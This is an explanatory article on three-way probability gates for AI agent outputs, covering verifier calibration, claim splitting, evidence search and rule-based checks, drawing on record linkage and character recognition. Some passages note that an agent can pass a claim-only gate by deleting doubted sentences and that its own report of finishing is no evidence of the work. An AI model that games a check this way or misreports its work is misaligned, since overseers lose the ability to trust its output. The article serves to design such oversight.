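# Gating AI agent outputs by probability: accept, human review and reject thresholds

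## What the three-way gate does and where it comes from

A probability gate determines which of an AI agent's outputs are used without human review. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as search or code execution. Its output is the final result, such as a report, an answer, or a change to code or data. An automatic system called the verifier checks the output and gives it a score between 0 and 1, representing the probability that it is correct. The gate is the rule that turns this score into an action. If the score is above the accept threshold, the output goes straight into use. If it is below the lower reject threshold, the system discards the output or sends it back to the agent. Scores between the two thresholds form the review band, where a person decides what happens to the output.

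Gates are used because human reviewers have limited time. Without one, either the agent acts on every answer and every error takes effect, or people review every answer and their time limits how many can be processed, as Alves and Vermeersch (2026) explain in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. The gate they test has a single threshold and sends every answer that scores below it to a person. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, study a gate that can accept an answer, reject it or send it for a further check. They call the automatic verifier "weak" and a check that settles the matter, such as human inspection, "strong". They prove that if the scores are accurate probabilities, then for any weighting of wrong acceptances, wrong rejections and uses of the strong check, some optimal rule uses two thresholds.

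### An example: a market report

Suppose a company asks an agent for a short report on one country's home battery market, and the report makes three factual claims: the market leader sold 41,000 units last year, total sales grew by 12%, and the second-largest supplier has left the market.

The verifier first splits the report into claims, which are statements that a checker can judge one at a time, and looks for evidence on each. The market leader's annual report gives the sales figure of 41,000. One trade body puts growth at 12% and another at 9% because they count different products. The verifier finds only a news item about one closed factory to support the claim about the supplier's departure. Based on this evidence, it scores the sales figure 0.98, the growth rate 0.82 and the departure 0.40. With an accept threshold of 0.95 and a reject threshold of 0.70, the gate accepts the sales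 figure and sends the growth rate to a person. It rejects the claim about the departure, so the agent has to find a better source or delete the sentence. These thresholds are examples, not standard values.

If the company wants one decision on the whole report, the verifier also has to combine the scores before the gate acts. If errors in the three claims were independent, the chance that all three are correct would be 0.98 × 0.82 × 0.40, or about 0.32, and the gate would reject the entire report, including the well-supported sales figure. Without the sentence about the departure, the product is 0.80 and the report goes to human review. The same scores and thresholds can therefore lead to different actions, depending on whether the gate acts on individual claims or whole outputs.

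### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely scores match the frequency of correct claims. If a verifier is well calibrated, about 82% of the claims it scores at 0.82 are correct. Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct claims from wrong ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. A verifier that gives every correct claim 0.3 and every wrong claim 0.2 discriminates perfectly, but is so poorly calibrated that a gate with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.70 would reject everything.

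A verifier can also be perfectly calibrated and still useless. Suppose 80% of an agent's claims are correct before any check (this share is the base rate), and a verifier gives every claim a score of 0.80 without reading it. Its calibration is perfect, because exactly 80% of the claims it scores at 0.80 are correct. But with an accept threshold of 0.95 and a reject threshold of 0.70, every claim goes to a person. If the company lowers the accept threshold to 0.75, the gate accepts every claim, including the 20% that are wrong. Kiyani and colleagues make the same point and say that a verifier also needs "sharpness", meaning scores that are often close to 0 or 1.

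Real scores can come close to this extreme. Alves and Vermeersch compared eight ways of scoring 10,705 answers from a small language model. They measured discrimination by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). When they prompted the model to state its own confidence, the scores were off by only 0.07 on average, one of the best calibration results in the comparison. But their ROC-AUC was 0.57, and no threshold gave a set of accepted answers that was at least 90% correct. A simple classifier that reads the model's internal state was off by 0.22 on average, but its ROC-AUC was 0.88, and it could accept 62.1% of all answers with 95% of those correct. The test used one model with two billion parameters and almost entirely one reading-comprehension dataset, so it is weak evidence about how well larger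 models rate themselves. It does show that calibration figures can rank verifiers in the wrong order for a gate.

### The formulas, on one hundred claims

The following invented test has one hundred claims with the three scores from the market report. People have established which claims are correct.

| Score | Claims | Correct | Share correct | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 59 | 56 | 0.949 | accept |
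| 0.82 | 25 | 20 | 0.80 | review |
| 0.40 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 | reject |
| All | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between score and observed frequency. Claims with the same or similar scores form a group k, with nₖ claims, a score sₖ and a share fₖ of correct ones, and N is the number of all claims:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |fₖ − sₖ|

Here that is 0.59 × 0.031 + 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.16 × 0.15, or about 0.047. On average the scores differ from the true frequency by almost five percentage points. They are too high for all three groups, though only slightly for the 0.82 group.

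The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. It is the mean squared distance between each claim's score sᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 / N) · Σᵢ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A correct claim with a score of 0.98 adds 0.0004 to the sum, and a wrong claim with the same score adds 0.9604, so confident errors increase it most. The Brier score for the hundred claims is 0.103. The Brier score is also "proper", which means that a forecaster who states anything other than their best estimate worsens their expected score (Siegert, 2013). If a claim has an 80% chance of being correct, a score of 0.80 has an expected penalty of 0.16, and exaggerating to 0.95 raises it to about 0.18.

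Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas, here with b for the base rate:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · (fₖ − sₖ)²

Resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · (fₖ − b)²

Uncertainty = b · (1 − b)

Reliability is the squared calibration error, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures discrimination, since it grows as the groups' frequencies move away from the base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and equals the Brier score of the useless verifier that always outputs 0.80. For the hundred claims, reliability is 0.004, resolution is 0.062 and uncertainty is 0.160. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty gives a Brier score of about 0.103 when calculated from the unrounded values.

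Siegert also offers a more intuitive reading, in which each score is replaced by its observed frequency, so that 0.98 becomes 0.949, 0.82 becomes 0.80 and 0.40 becomes 0.25. This lowers the Brier score from 0.103 to 0.098, and the drop is the reliability term. The resolution is the difference between 0.098 and the base-rate verifier's score of 0.160. Anyone with enough labelled claims can make the replacement, but no such relabelling improves the verifier's resolution. Zhu and Ebert describe the same asymmetry in weather forecasts. In the comparison by Alves and Vermeersch, a standard rescaling cut the internal-state classifier's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing how it ranked the answers.

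When a verifier gives continuous scores, almost every score occurs only once, so the tester has to group scores into bins. The results depend somewhat on the choice of bins. With binned scores, the three parts no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, and if there are nearly as many bins as claims, the observed frequencies are mostly noise. An ECE reported without its bins and sample size is therefore hard to compare with another.

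### Two error rates with different denominators

In the table, 20 of the 100 claims are wrong, and the gate accepts 3 of them. The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong claims that the gate accepts, is 3 out of 20, or 15%. The gate accepts 59 claims in total, so its coverage, the share of all claims that it accepts without review, is 59%. The accepted error rate, the share of accepted claims that are wrong, is 3 out of 59, or 5.1%. The company that uses the accepted claims needs this last rate, because it measures how reliable those claims are.

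The link between the two error rates runs through the base rate. If a is the share of correct claims that the gate accepts and f is the false acceptance rate, then

accepted error rate = (1 − b) · f / (b · a + (1 − b) · f)

With b = 0.80, a = 0.70 and f = 0.15, this gives 0.03 / 0.59, the 5.1% from the table. If the verifier and thresholds stay the same but the agent gets harder work and only half of its claims are correct, the accepted error rate rises to 17.6%. On easy work with a base rate of 95%, it falls to 1.1%. A buyer therefore can't work out the accepted error rate from a supplier's false acceptance rate without also knowing how often the agent is right.

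Alves and Vermeersch observed a shift of this kind when they moved their classifier from the datasets they had trained it on to six unfamiliar ones and kept the threshold at 0.5. The language model's own accuracy was 81% on the original datasets and 65% on the new ones. The accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%, so the accepted error rate more than doubled. A calculation from their figures puts the false acceptance rate at roughly one wrong answer in six in both settings. Correct answers also scored lower on the new datasets, and Alves and Vermeersch do not claim to separate this effect from that of the base rate.

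The gate also makes errors at the lower end. Of the 16 claims it rejects, 4 are correct, which is 5% of all the correct claims. Nobody sees these errors, because rejected claims also bypass the reviewer. Kiyani and colleagues track the share of wrong responses that are accepted, the share of correct responses that are rejected, and the frequency of strong checks. Lowering any one of the three tends to raise another.

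### Record linkage and character recognition

The idea of three actions is much older than language models. Statistical offices have long needed to match entries in two files, such as a census and a health register, that refer to the same person. LIMSWiki's *Record linkage* traces the problem to a 1946 article by Halbert Dunn and its probabilistic treatment to Howard Newcombe in 1959. Fellegi and Sunter, at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, gave it a formal theory in *Theory for Record Linkage* in 1969.

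Their method compares two records field by field and records the pattern of agreement, for example the same surname, a different street and a missing birth year. It then estimates how probable that pattern is among matching pairs and among non-matching pairs, and divides the first probability by the second. A high ratio is evidence for a match, and agreement on a rare surname raises it more than agreement on a common one. If errors in different fields are independent, the logarithm of the overall ratio is the sum of the logarithms for the individual fields. The rule classifies a pair as a link if its ratio is above an upper threshold, as a non-link if it is below a lower threshold, and as a "possible link" if it falls between them. A clerk has to examine the possible links.

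Fellegi and Sunter fixed two error levels in advance, the share of unmatched pairs that the rule links and the share of matched pairs that it fails to link. They then proved that their rule leaves the fewest possible pairs undecided at those levels. They wanted to minimise undecided pairs because these need "expensive manual linkage operations". The first error level is a false acceptance rate. They point out that their result does not depend on how many pairs match, but that number matters a great deal to anyone using the linked file because it affects what share of the links are false. Two files of 100,000 records each form ten billion pairs, of which at most 100,000 match if neither file has duplicates. Even if the rule wrongly links only one unmatched pair in a million, it produces about 10,000 false links.

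Computer-assisted matching could save a lot of labour. Eustat's *Record Linkage*, a set of slides from the Basque statistics office, compares it with matching done entirely by clerks. The all-clerical operation took 3,000 clerks six months and had 5% false matches. A computer-assisted operation in 1990 took 200 clerks six weeks and had 0.2% false matches. The operations may have differed in other ways, so the computer may not account for the whole improvement. People often set the thresholds by judgment. Resnick (2017) describes the upper cutoff in practice as the score above which pairs are "almost certainly" matches, calls that phrase indefinite, and leaves the choice to people who know what the linked data are for.

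C. K. Chow reached a similar rule while studying machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions and looked for the reading system with the lowest expected loss. His 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in the collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, works out the consequences. The machine computes the probability of each possible character and accepts the most probable one if its probability is at least 1 − t. Otherwise it withholds a decision, and the pattern goes to "rescan or manual inspection". Chow's "reject" is therefore closer to the review band of a three-way gate than to its reject band. The number t is the normalised loss from withholding a decision, and the expected share of errors among accepted patterns never exceeds t.

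Chow also proved that one can compute the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without identifying any errors. This would avoid checking the accepted outputs, which is the work the gate is supposed to save, but it works only if the probabilities are right. In the table above, the accepted claims all have a score of 0.98, so a calculation from the scores alone predicts an accepted error rate of 2%, while the true rate is 5.1%.

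With only two classes, correct and wrong, Chow's rule also has two thresholds on the score, 1 − t and t. For t = 0.05, it accepts an output above 0.95 and declares it wrong only below 0.05. The example gate is far from symmetric. It rejects everything below 0.70, including outputs that are more likely to be correct than wrong, which makes sense only where losing a correct output is a small loss compared with the effort of a review.

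### What is different about an agent's output

A scanned character belongs to one of a few dozen classes, and two records either describe the same person or do not. As Dalitz notes, Chow assumed that all classes and probabilities are known beforehand, but nobody can list every possible market report and give each a probability. Splitting the report into claims avoids this problem because each claim, like each pair of records, has only two possible classes, correct or wrong. However, the verifier then checks only what the report contains. If the agent left out a safety recall of the market leader's batteries, all three claims could score 0.98 and the report would still mislead the company. Correctness is also less clear-cut for claims than for characters or records, since the 12% growth figure matches one trade body's count but not the other's.

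The more claims a report contains, the more likely it is to include an error, a problem that did not arise with single characters. Forty claims with well-calibrated scores of 0.98 would each pass the gate, but if their errors are independent, the whole report has only about a 45% chance of being error-free.

When an agent's work is rejected, the agent also writes something new for the verifier to score, whereas a character stays the same when it is scanned again. In Kiyani and colleagues' set-up, a rejection can trigger another attempt at the same problem until a budget runs out. Repeated attempts give errors more chances to get through. If an agent cannot do a task, the verifier accepts each wrong attempt with a probability of 15%, and the system sends everything else back, then the chance that a wrong output passes within three independent attempts is 39%.

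## Splitting an agent's output into claims that can be checked

The three claims in the market report were easy to tell apart. Real reports mix facts with opinions, advice and transitions, often within one sentence, so the verifier has to extract the claims before it can score them. A language model usually does this by following written instructions.

### The steps on one sentence

Suppose the report introduces the market leader, then continues: "Last year it sold an impressive 41,000 units, while total sales grew by 12% and the second-largest supplier left the market."

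The verifier first selects what someone could check. The sentence stays because it asserts facts, but the word "impressive" goes because it is an opinion. A sentence such as "Buyers should act soon" would drop out entirely. Next, the verifier splits the sentence into single statements and restores the context that each one has lost. "It" becomes the market leader (in practice, the company's name), "last year" becomes 2025, and "the market" becomes the country's home battery market. This gives three claims:

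- The market leader sold 41,000 home batteries in the country in 2025.
- Total home battery sales in the country grew by 12% in 2025.
- The second-largest supplier left the country's home battery market in 2025.

Finally, the verifier removes duplicate claims. Reports often repeat a figure in their summary, and counting it twice distorts any score for the whole report. For example, if the report's score is a product of claim scores, counting the growth figure's 0.82 twice gives 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.67, which is below the reject threshold of 0.70, although the second mention adds no new risk of error.

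A careless split can change the meaning. Because the sentence starts with the market leader, a model might write the second claim as "The market leader's total sales grew by 12% in 2025." The verifier then looks up the company's own growth, finds a different number and rejects a claim the agent never made. Dropping a qualifier can also cause errors. If the agent specified which products the 12% growth covers but the claim doesn't, the verifier mistakes the two trade bodies' different counts for a contradiction.

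### From FActScore to Claimify

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) describes the methods that made this approach common. FActScore (2023) splits biographies written by language models into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and calculates the share supported by evidence. SAFE (2024) builds on FActScore's instructions and restores missing context in a separate step. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims.

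These aims produce different lists of claims from the same text. Hu and colleagues give the example of a passage about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, that ends by naming factors its success will depend on. FActScore's method produces eight claims, including "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which nobody can check without knowing what it is a factor in. VeriScore's method produces five and leaves out the factors. Fixed instructions for splitting text may also work poorly when the density of facts varies between texts, according to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025).

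Claimify, a later method from Microsoft Research, adds a step for ambiguity. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes how a language model reads each sentence with its context and the user's question. The model removes content that can't be verified, then checks the rest for words or grammar with more than one possible meaning. For example, a sentence about two technologies at two companies may mean that each company uses both or that each uses one. If the context makes the meaning clear, the model rewrites the sentence and then splits it into claims. Otherwise it discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.

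Discarding sentences that produce no claims is risky in a gate, because they get no score and go into use unchecked unless the gate has a rule for them. A safer gate records these sentences and sends any that may contain facts to a person.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three methods from 2024 (SAFE, VeriScore and DnD) on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted the claims and did most of the grading.

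| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details covered | Verdicts that change with full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.5% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 13.0% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 12.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 11.9% |

VeriScore's claims almost always follow from the text, but it misses 44% of the checkable details. DnD misses the fewest details, but about one in nine of its claims does not follow from the text. SAFE and DnD extracted claims from more than 90% of the sentences that human annotators judged to contain no factual claim.

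For the last column, Metropolitansky and Larson had the model write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, then searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. For example, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems clear on its own, but Smith was talking about electric vehicles on a podcast, and a search might find that he opposes regulation of something else. With every method, the two versions got different verdicts for about one claim in eight. Some of these differences may come from the separate searches, which can return different pages. The figures in the table are for Google searches only.

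Agents produce plans, search notes and drafts as well as a final report. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits each claim to 15 words and recommends extracting claims only from the final answer when a model reasons at length first. In the paper's tests, the reasoning yielded many intermediate claims with poorly calibrated scores, which diluted the answer's score.

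### Whether finer splitting helps

The main argument for splitting is that a true part of a statement can hide a false one. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how a verifier that judges a whole statement at once may accept it when the evidence strongly supports two parts but contradicts the third. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) repeatedly found this pattern where the splitting model had left a compound statement whole.

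Claims are also easier to judge consistently than sentences. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, had GPT-4o regrade text that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had already graded. The two models agreed on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences. The base rate of correctness also depends on the unit. In biographies written by GPT-4o, 79% of the claims were correct but only 53% of the sentences, mainly because one wrong claim makes the whole sentence wrong. An accepted error rate measured on claims therefore doesn't carry over to sentences.

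However, it is hard to say where splitting should stop. Metropolitansky and Larson start with a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York, and repeated splitting produces the claim "California exists". People and models also stop at different points. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT produced more claims in 48 of them.

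Hu and colleagues tested how splitting affects the final verdict. They gave several verifiers the same texts, either whole or split by one of three methods, and combined the claim scores into one verdict on each text. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported texts and on unsupported ones, so guessing gives 50%. On statements from Wikipedia, FActScore's method produced 3.9 claims per statement. This splitting raised the balanced accuracy of a weak verifier, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of a stronger one, MiniCheck, from 80.0% to 71.1%.

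With the same verifier, splitting could help or hurt depending on the method. On answers from ChatGPT, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% without splitting, 67.3% with VeriScore's five claims per answer, and 57.9% with FActScore's 8.7. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which shorter claims are easier to judge, but each extra claim adds another chance of a bad search or a faulty split. When they had a model look for errors in FActScore's claims and revise them, the score rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, so repairable faults caused much of the loss.

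*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the verifier of that name, reports that splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed results for specialised verifiers. Splitting also multiplied the cost by two to four, so the paper advises against it until it clearly improves accuracy. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into yes/no questions made verification worse, because some of the questions led the model to reason about side issues.

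The results may depend on whether each claim comes with its own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested this on 399 rumours from Twitter, which they split into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators marked the evidence for each small claim and judged whether it was true. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged the whole rumours. The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and count both missed and false verdicts:

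| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole rumour with all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Small claims, all evidence repeated for each, human verdicts | 0.587 |
| Small claims, matching evidence for each, human verdicts | 0.627 |
| Small claims, matching evidence for each, no verdicts | 0.549 |

Only the gain to 0.627 was statistically significant, and it relied on human verdicts that an automatic verifier wouldn't have. Without them, the result was slightly worse than with no splitting. When Qwen3-14B predicted the verdicts on the small claims, F1 on a smaller test set was 0.60 with matching evidence and 0.43 with repeated evidence. Splitting is therefore not worth doing if the verifier checks every claim against the same documents.

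These experiments all measure one verdict on a whole text. If a gate acts on individual claims, splitting also keeps one doubtful claim from delaying the rest of the report. Akhter and colleagues leave open whether splitting a text into claims helps human fact-checkers find the disputed part or just gives them more to read.

### A manual check of 410 claims

Bouchard and colleagues also checked the splitting. Gemini 2.5 Flash had split 15 responses into 410 claims. Three responses were biographies, and there were three each on chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Two of the researchers compared the claims with the responses and judged 409 claims (99.8%) to be faithful. They found that 13 claims (3.2%) were accurate but not understandable alone, and that the splitting had missed three claims.

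A claim is "faithful" here if it matches the response, even if the response is wrong. If the 410 claims were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would put the rate of unfaithful claims below about 1.4% and the rate of claims that need more context between 1.7% and 5.4%. But claims from one response share a subject and a style, and a model that misreads one name can repeat the error in many claims. For such faults, the effective sample size is closer to 15, the number of responses, than to 410. If a fault affects 10% of responses, a random sample of 15 has about a 20% chance of missing it.

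The check is good evidence that a current model rarely distorts short factual texts about well-documented subjects. It can't show how often rare failures occur, or how well the method works on an agent's report full of tables, conditions and comparisons. Even the 3.2% rate of unclear claims means almost one per response, because each response contained about 27 claims. Being understandable is also a weaker requirement than getting the same verdict once the context is restored, and about one claim in eight failed that stricter requirement in Metropolitansky and Larson's test.

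*VetScore* (2026) found more problems when it checked veterinary answers. Of 120 text segments, 11 (9%) were split incorrectly, including five with slight changes of meaning but none with omissions. A segment can contain several claims, so the 9% is not directly comparable with the rates per claim. Correcting the faulty splits changed those segments' scores by 0.07 on average. That change is small for most purposes, but it could move a segment from 0.92 to 0.99, past an accept threshold of 0.95.

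### What a list of true claims can miss

Even a faithful list of claims can lose the connections between them. Hu and colleagues found that splitting can drop causal, comparative and contrastive links. Suppose the agent writes that the market leader sold 41,000 units because the second-largest supplier left. A splitter may turn this into one claim about sales and another about the departure. Both can be true even if the departure didn't cause the sales, and the verifier never checks the causal link. To prevent this, the splitter has to include that link as a third claim.

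An agent can also record its inferences while it works. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a data analysis agent that does this with two commands. One attaches a statement to a computed value, and the other links a new conclusion to the earlier statements it relies on, with a reason. A checker can then trace each statement in the answer back to the raw data. The recorded evidence supported 87.6% of the claims in this agent's answers, compared with 78.5% for the best conventional agent, which ran on GPT-5.4. Jin and colleagues note that the system guarantees a recorded source for each statement about a computed value, but someone still has to judge whether the statement describes that value correctly.

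True claims can also add up to a false impression. A sentence saying that the market leader sold 41,000 units while the market grew 12% suggests that the company is doing well. If it sold 52,000 units the year before, its sales fell by about a fifth, yet both claims would pass. To catch this, the verifier would have to state and check the implied claim that the company is doing well. Akhter and colleagues describe an earlier dataset, ClaimDecomp, that includes implied claims, but these came from fact-checks journalists had already written, which a verifier doesn't have for a new report.

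The list also doesn't show whether the agent did what the company asked. If the company wanted to know whether to enter the market, a report with three true claims and no recommendation has failed. The missing safety recall from the earlier example is the same kind of failure. A gate that checks only the claims in the output even encourages the agent to say less, because the agent can pass by deleting whatever the verifier doubts.

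### Claims from the assignment

The remedy is to derive a second set of claims from the assignment. Suppose the company asked for last year's sales, changes among the largest suppliers, any safety recalls, and advice on whether to enter the market. The verifier can turn this into claims about the report:

- The report gives the market leader's sales for 2025.
- The report covers every change among the three largest suppliers in 2025.
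- The report mentions every safety recall of home batteries in the country in 2025.
- The report recommends for or against entering the market, and its evidence supports the recommendation.

The verifier can check the first claim by reading the report. Checking the claims about suppliers and recalls requires searching for events the agent may have left out, and checking the recommendation requires judging an inference. The verifier should list what to look for before it reads the output, so that the agent's choice of topics doesn't influence the list.

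Checking requirements also prevents an agent from passing the gate by deleting a true sentence that scored low. Suppose the agent deletes the sentence about the supplier's departure because of its low score. If the supplier did leave, the claim about changes among suppliers becomes false. The gate should apply that claim's score to the whole report, because there is no single sentence to remove. When the task is to change something, the verifier has to inspect the result. For example, if an agent was asked to update prices in a database, the verifier should check that the database now contains the new prices, because the agent's message that it has finished is no evidence of this.

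The verifier's list may omit anything the assignment doesn't mention, such as recalls. A broad requirement, such as "the report mentions everything that could change the decision", covers more, but no search can establish it with near certainty, so an accurate score would usually leave it to a person. The verifier can also make mistakes when it splits the assignment, since "the largest suppliers" might mean the largest by units sold or by revenue. The company can correct such mistakes by reading the list once before the agent starts, and if it orders the same report every month, it can reuse the corrected list.

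## Finding evidence and judging whether it supports a claim

For each claim on the list, the verifier turns the claim into search queries, retrieves passages or tool records, and judges whether they support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecided. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual order in fact-checkers that use language models.

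An agent might claim that total home battery sales in the country grew by 12% in 2025. A search that repeats the claim tends to find pages that repeat the 12%, so the verifier should also look up the 2024 and 2025 sales totals and calculate the growth itself. If the agent worked on a database or a program, the evidence is a tool record instead of a web page, such as a query result, the changed file or test output.

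*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) defines three verdicts for sentences in long research reports. A sentence is "supported" if at least one source backs every factual part of it, directly or by valid inference, and no equally credible source contradicts any part. It is "contradictory" if a reliable source refutes some part and no equally strong evidence backs that part. Other factual sentences are "inconclusive", because evidence is missing or the sources conflict with no clear resolution. The growth claim is inconclusive as written, since one trade body gives 12% and the other 9%. It would be supported if it specified which products the first trade body counts.

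Many tests merge contradicted and undecided claims into a single "unsupported" verdict, but a gate should keep them separate. It can return a contradicted claim to the agent with the contrary evidence, while an undecided claim may only need a better search or a person who knows the field.

Searching takes time and money, so Wang and colleagues let the model's confidence determine how much it searches. They measure how strongly the model favors "true" over "false", and how consistent its explanations are when they ask it to assume first that the claim is true and then that it is false. If both measures are high, the model answers without searching. If only one is high, it runs a targeted search, and if both are low, it searches repeatedly. With GPT-4o, the method's F1 scores on three benchmarks were 0.02 to 0.08 higher than those of the best of four other fact-checkers.

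Answering from memory works better for well-known facts than for recent figures such as last year's battery sales, which may be more recent than the model's training data. It also leaves a reviewer no evidence to inspect. *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a research agent of the same name, addresses this with a measure called "observed support", which credits a correct answer only if it can be recovered from the evidence the agent saved.

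### What a source says and what is true

A claim can match its cited source and still be false. Suppose the market leader's annual report gives sales of 41,000 units, but the company counts every battery it shipped to dealers, including thousands that no customer has bought. An agent that repeats this figure cites the report accurately but overstates how many batteries customers bought. Huang and colleagues point out that checking only citations also misses claims without a citation, and passes claims whose source is outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

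In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a verifier that judges whether a passage supports a claim. They ran it on PubMedQA, a dataset whose labels give the yes-or-no conclusions of medical studies, and its verdicts agreed with the labels barely more often than chance. They intended this result as a reminder that their verifier checks citations, not conclusions.

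To judge whether a claim is correct, a gate's verifier has to consider whether the source is reliable and what other sources report, as well as whether the citation supports the claim. In PANINI-DR, the verifier checks whether the evidence supports each proposed answer and whether it distinguishes that answer from plausible alternatives. In one example, the question is who was US president when Egypt and Israel signed the Camp David Accords in 1978. A passage about Ronald Reagan's presidency may be accurate, but his dates in office rule him out.

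### How DeepFact-Eval searches

Huang and colleagues built a verifier, DeepFact-Eval, for reports on technical research questions. Applied to the growth claim, it would work like this:

1. It reads the whole report to establish what the sentence means, for example which country and which kinds of battery it covers.
2. It writes several different queries to find relevant documents, such as trade body statistics, government registers of installed batteries and market studies.
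3. It retrieves documents through Google Search, and a language model summarises each one.
4. It asks follow-up questions about details that the summaries leave out. For the trade body's document, it might ask whether the 12% refers to units or storage capacity, and whether it includes batteries for businesses.
5. It decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, and if the budget allows, it returns to the second step with new queries. Otherwise it gives a verdict and its reasons.

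The follow-up questions are the main difference from older fact-checkers such as SAFE, which judge a claim from the short snippets that a search engine returns. Huang and colleagues compared the methods on 621 sentences from 15 reports, with GPT-4.1 as the underlying model:

| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported sentences accepted | Accepted sentences that are supported | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
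| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten sentences at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | 76.4% | $0.21 |

Roughly 60% of the sentences were supported, so a verifier that accepted every sentence would have been more accurate than SAFE. SAFE often returns "unsupported" because its search fails. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that Huang and colleagues turned into a verifier, makes the opposite error and accepts passages as evidence when they are only on the same topic. Its false acceptance rate, calculated from the published figures, is above 70%, compared with about 20% for both SAFE and DeepFact-Eval. DeepFact-Eval's longer search therefore lets through about as many wrong sentences as SAFE's but rejects far fewer correct ones.

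Even so, about 14% of the sentences that DeepFact-Eval accepts are unsupported, nearly three times what an accept threshold of 0.95 is meant to allow. Using GPT-5, a stronger model, raised the accuracy to 87.2%. The test may also overstate DeepFact-Eval's accuracy, because experts revised the labels after reading verdicts from several verifiers, including DeepFact-Eval. Working alone, the experts were right on only 61% of hidden test sentences. Checking is also expensive, at $232 for a report with 200 such sentences, or $42 if they are checked in groups of ten.

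### Checks that ordinary code can settle

Code can check, without a language model, whether a link resolves, whether a quotation appears in the cited document, whether a publication date falls within a given period, whether the rows of a table add up to the stated total, and whether a program passes its tests. It gives the same result every time, and a log can show which rule failed. PANINI-DR uses code to check, for example, that the answer to a "when" question is a date and has evidence attached, before a model reads the evidence.

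Checks such as whether a link works or a quotation is accurate don't establish that the source supports the claim. A working link can lead to an irrelevant page, and the sentence after an accurate quotation may reverse its meaning. Failing one of these checks is often enough to reject a claim, but accepting it usually requires more evidence.

A small simulation of a rule-based system called Ancestor illustrates this asymmetry. Its developer described it in a forum post, without peer review. Each citation starts with 100 points and loses some for an old source, a suspicious web domain or wording typical of conspiracy theories. In the first run, the rules accepted all 100 genuine citations. In a second run with about 48 genuine and 52 fabricated citations, they rejected 19, all fabricated. The other 33 fabricated citations passed, including many health claims without obvious warning signs.

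The false acceptance rate was therefore 63%, and about 41% of the accepted citations were fabricated. The developer wrote the fabricated entries by hand and designed the rules to catch obvious misinformation, so the figures are weak evidence about real citations. The rules also didn't check the citations against a registry, which would be a more direct way to find sources that don't exist.

### Whether models can tell which checks suit code

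Someone has to decide whether code or a model runs each check. A company can sort its own rules in advance, but an agent in finance or healthcare also has to follow regulators' rules, and one rule can contain several conditions. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment. If code makes that decision, it may pass every disclosure that mentions a conflict. Using a model to compare the dates would only waste money.

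Rhodes tested whether language models can do this sorting. The test used 832 conditions from six collections, including the EU's AI Act, guidance from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, and the rules of a credit agent in use. Four models from three companies labelled each condition as suitable for code or in need of judgment. Repeating this with varied instructions and wording produced about 22,000 labels. Rhodes measured agreement between models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

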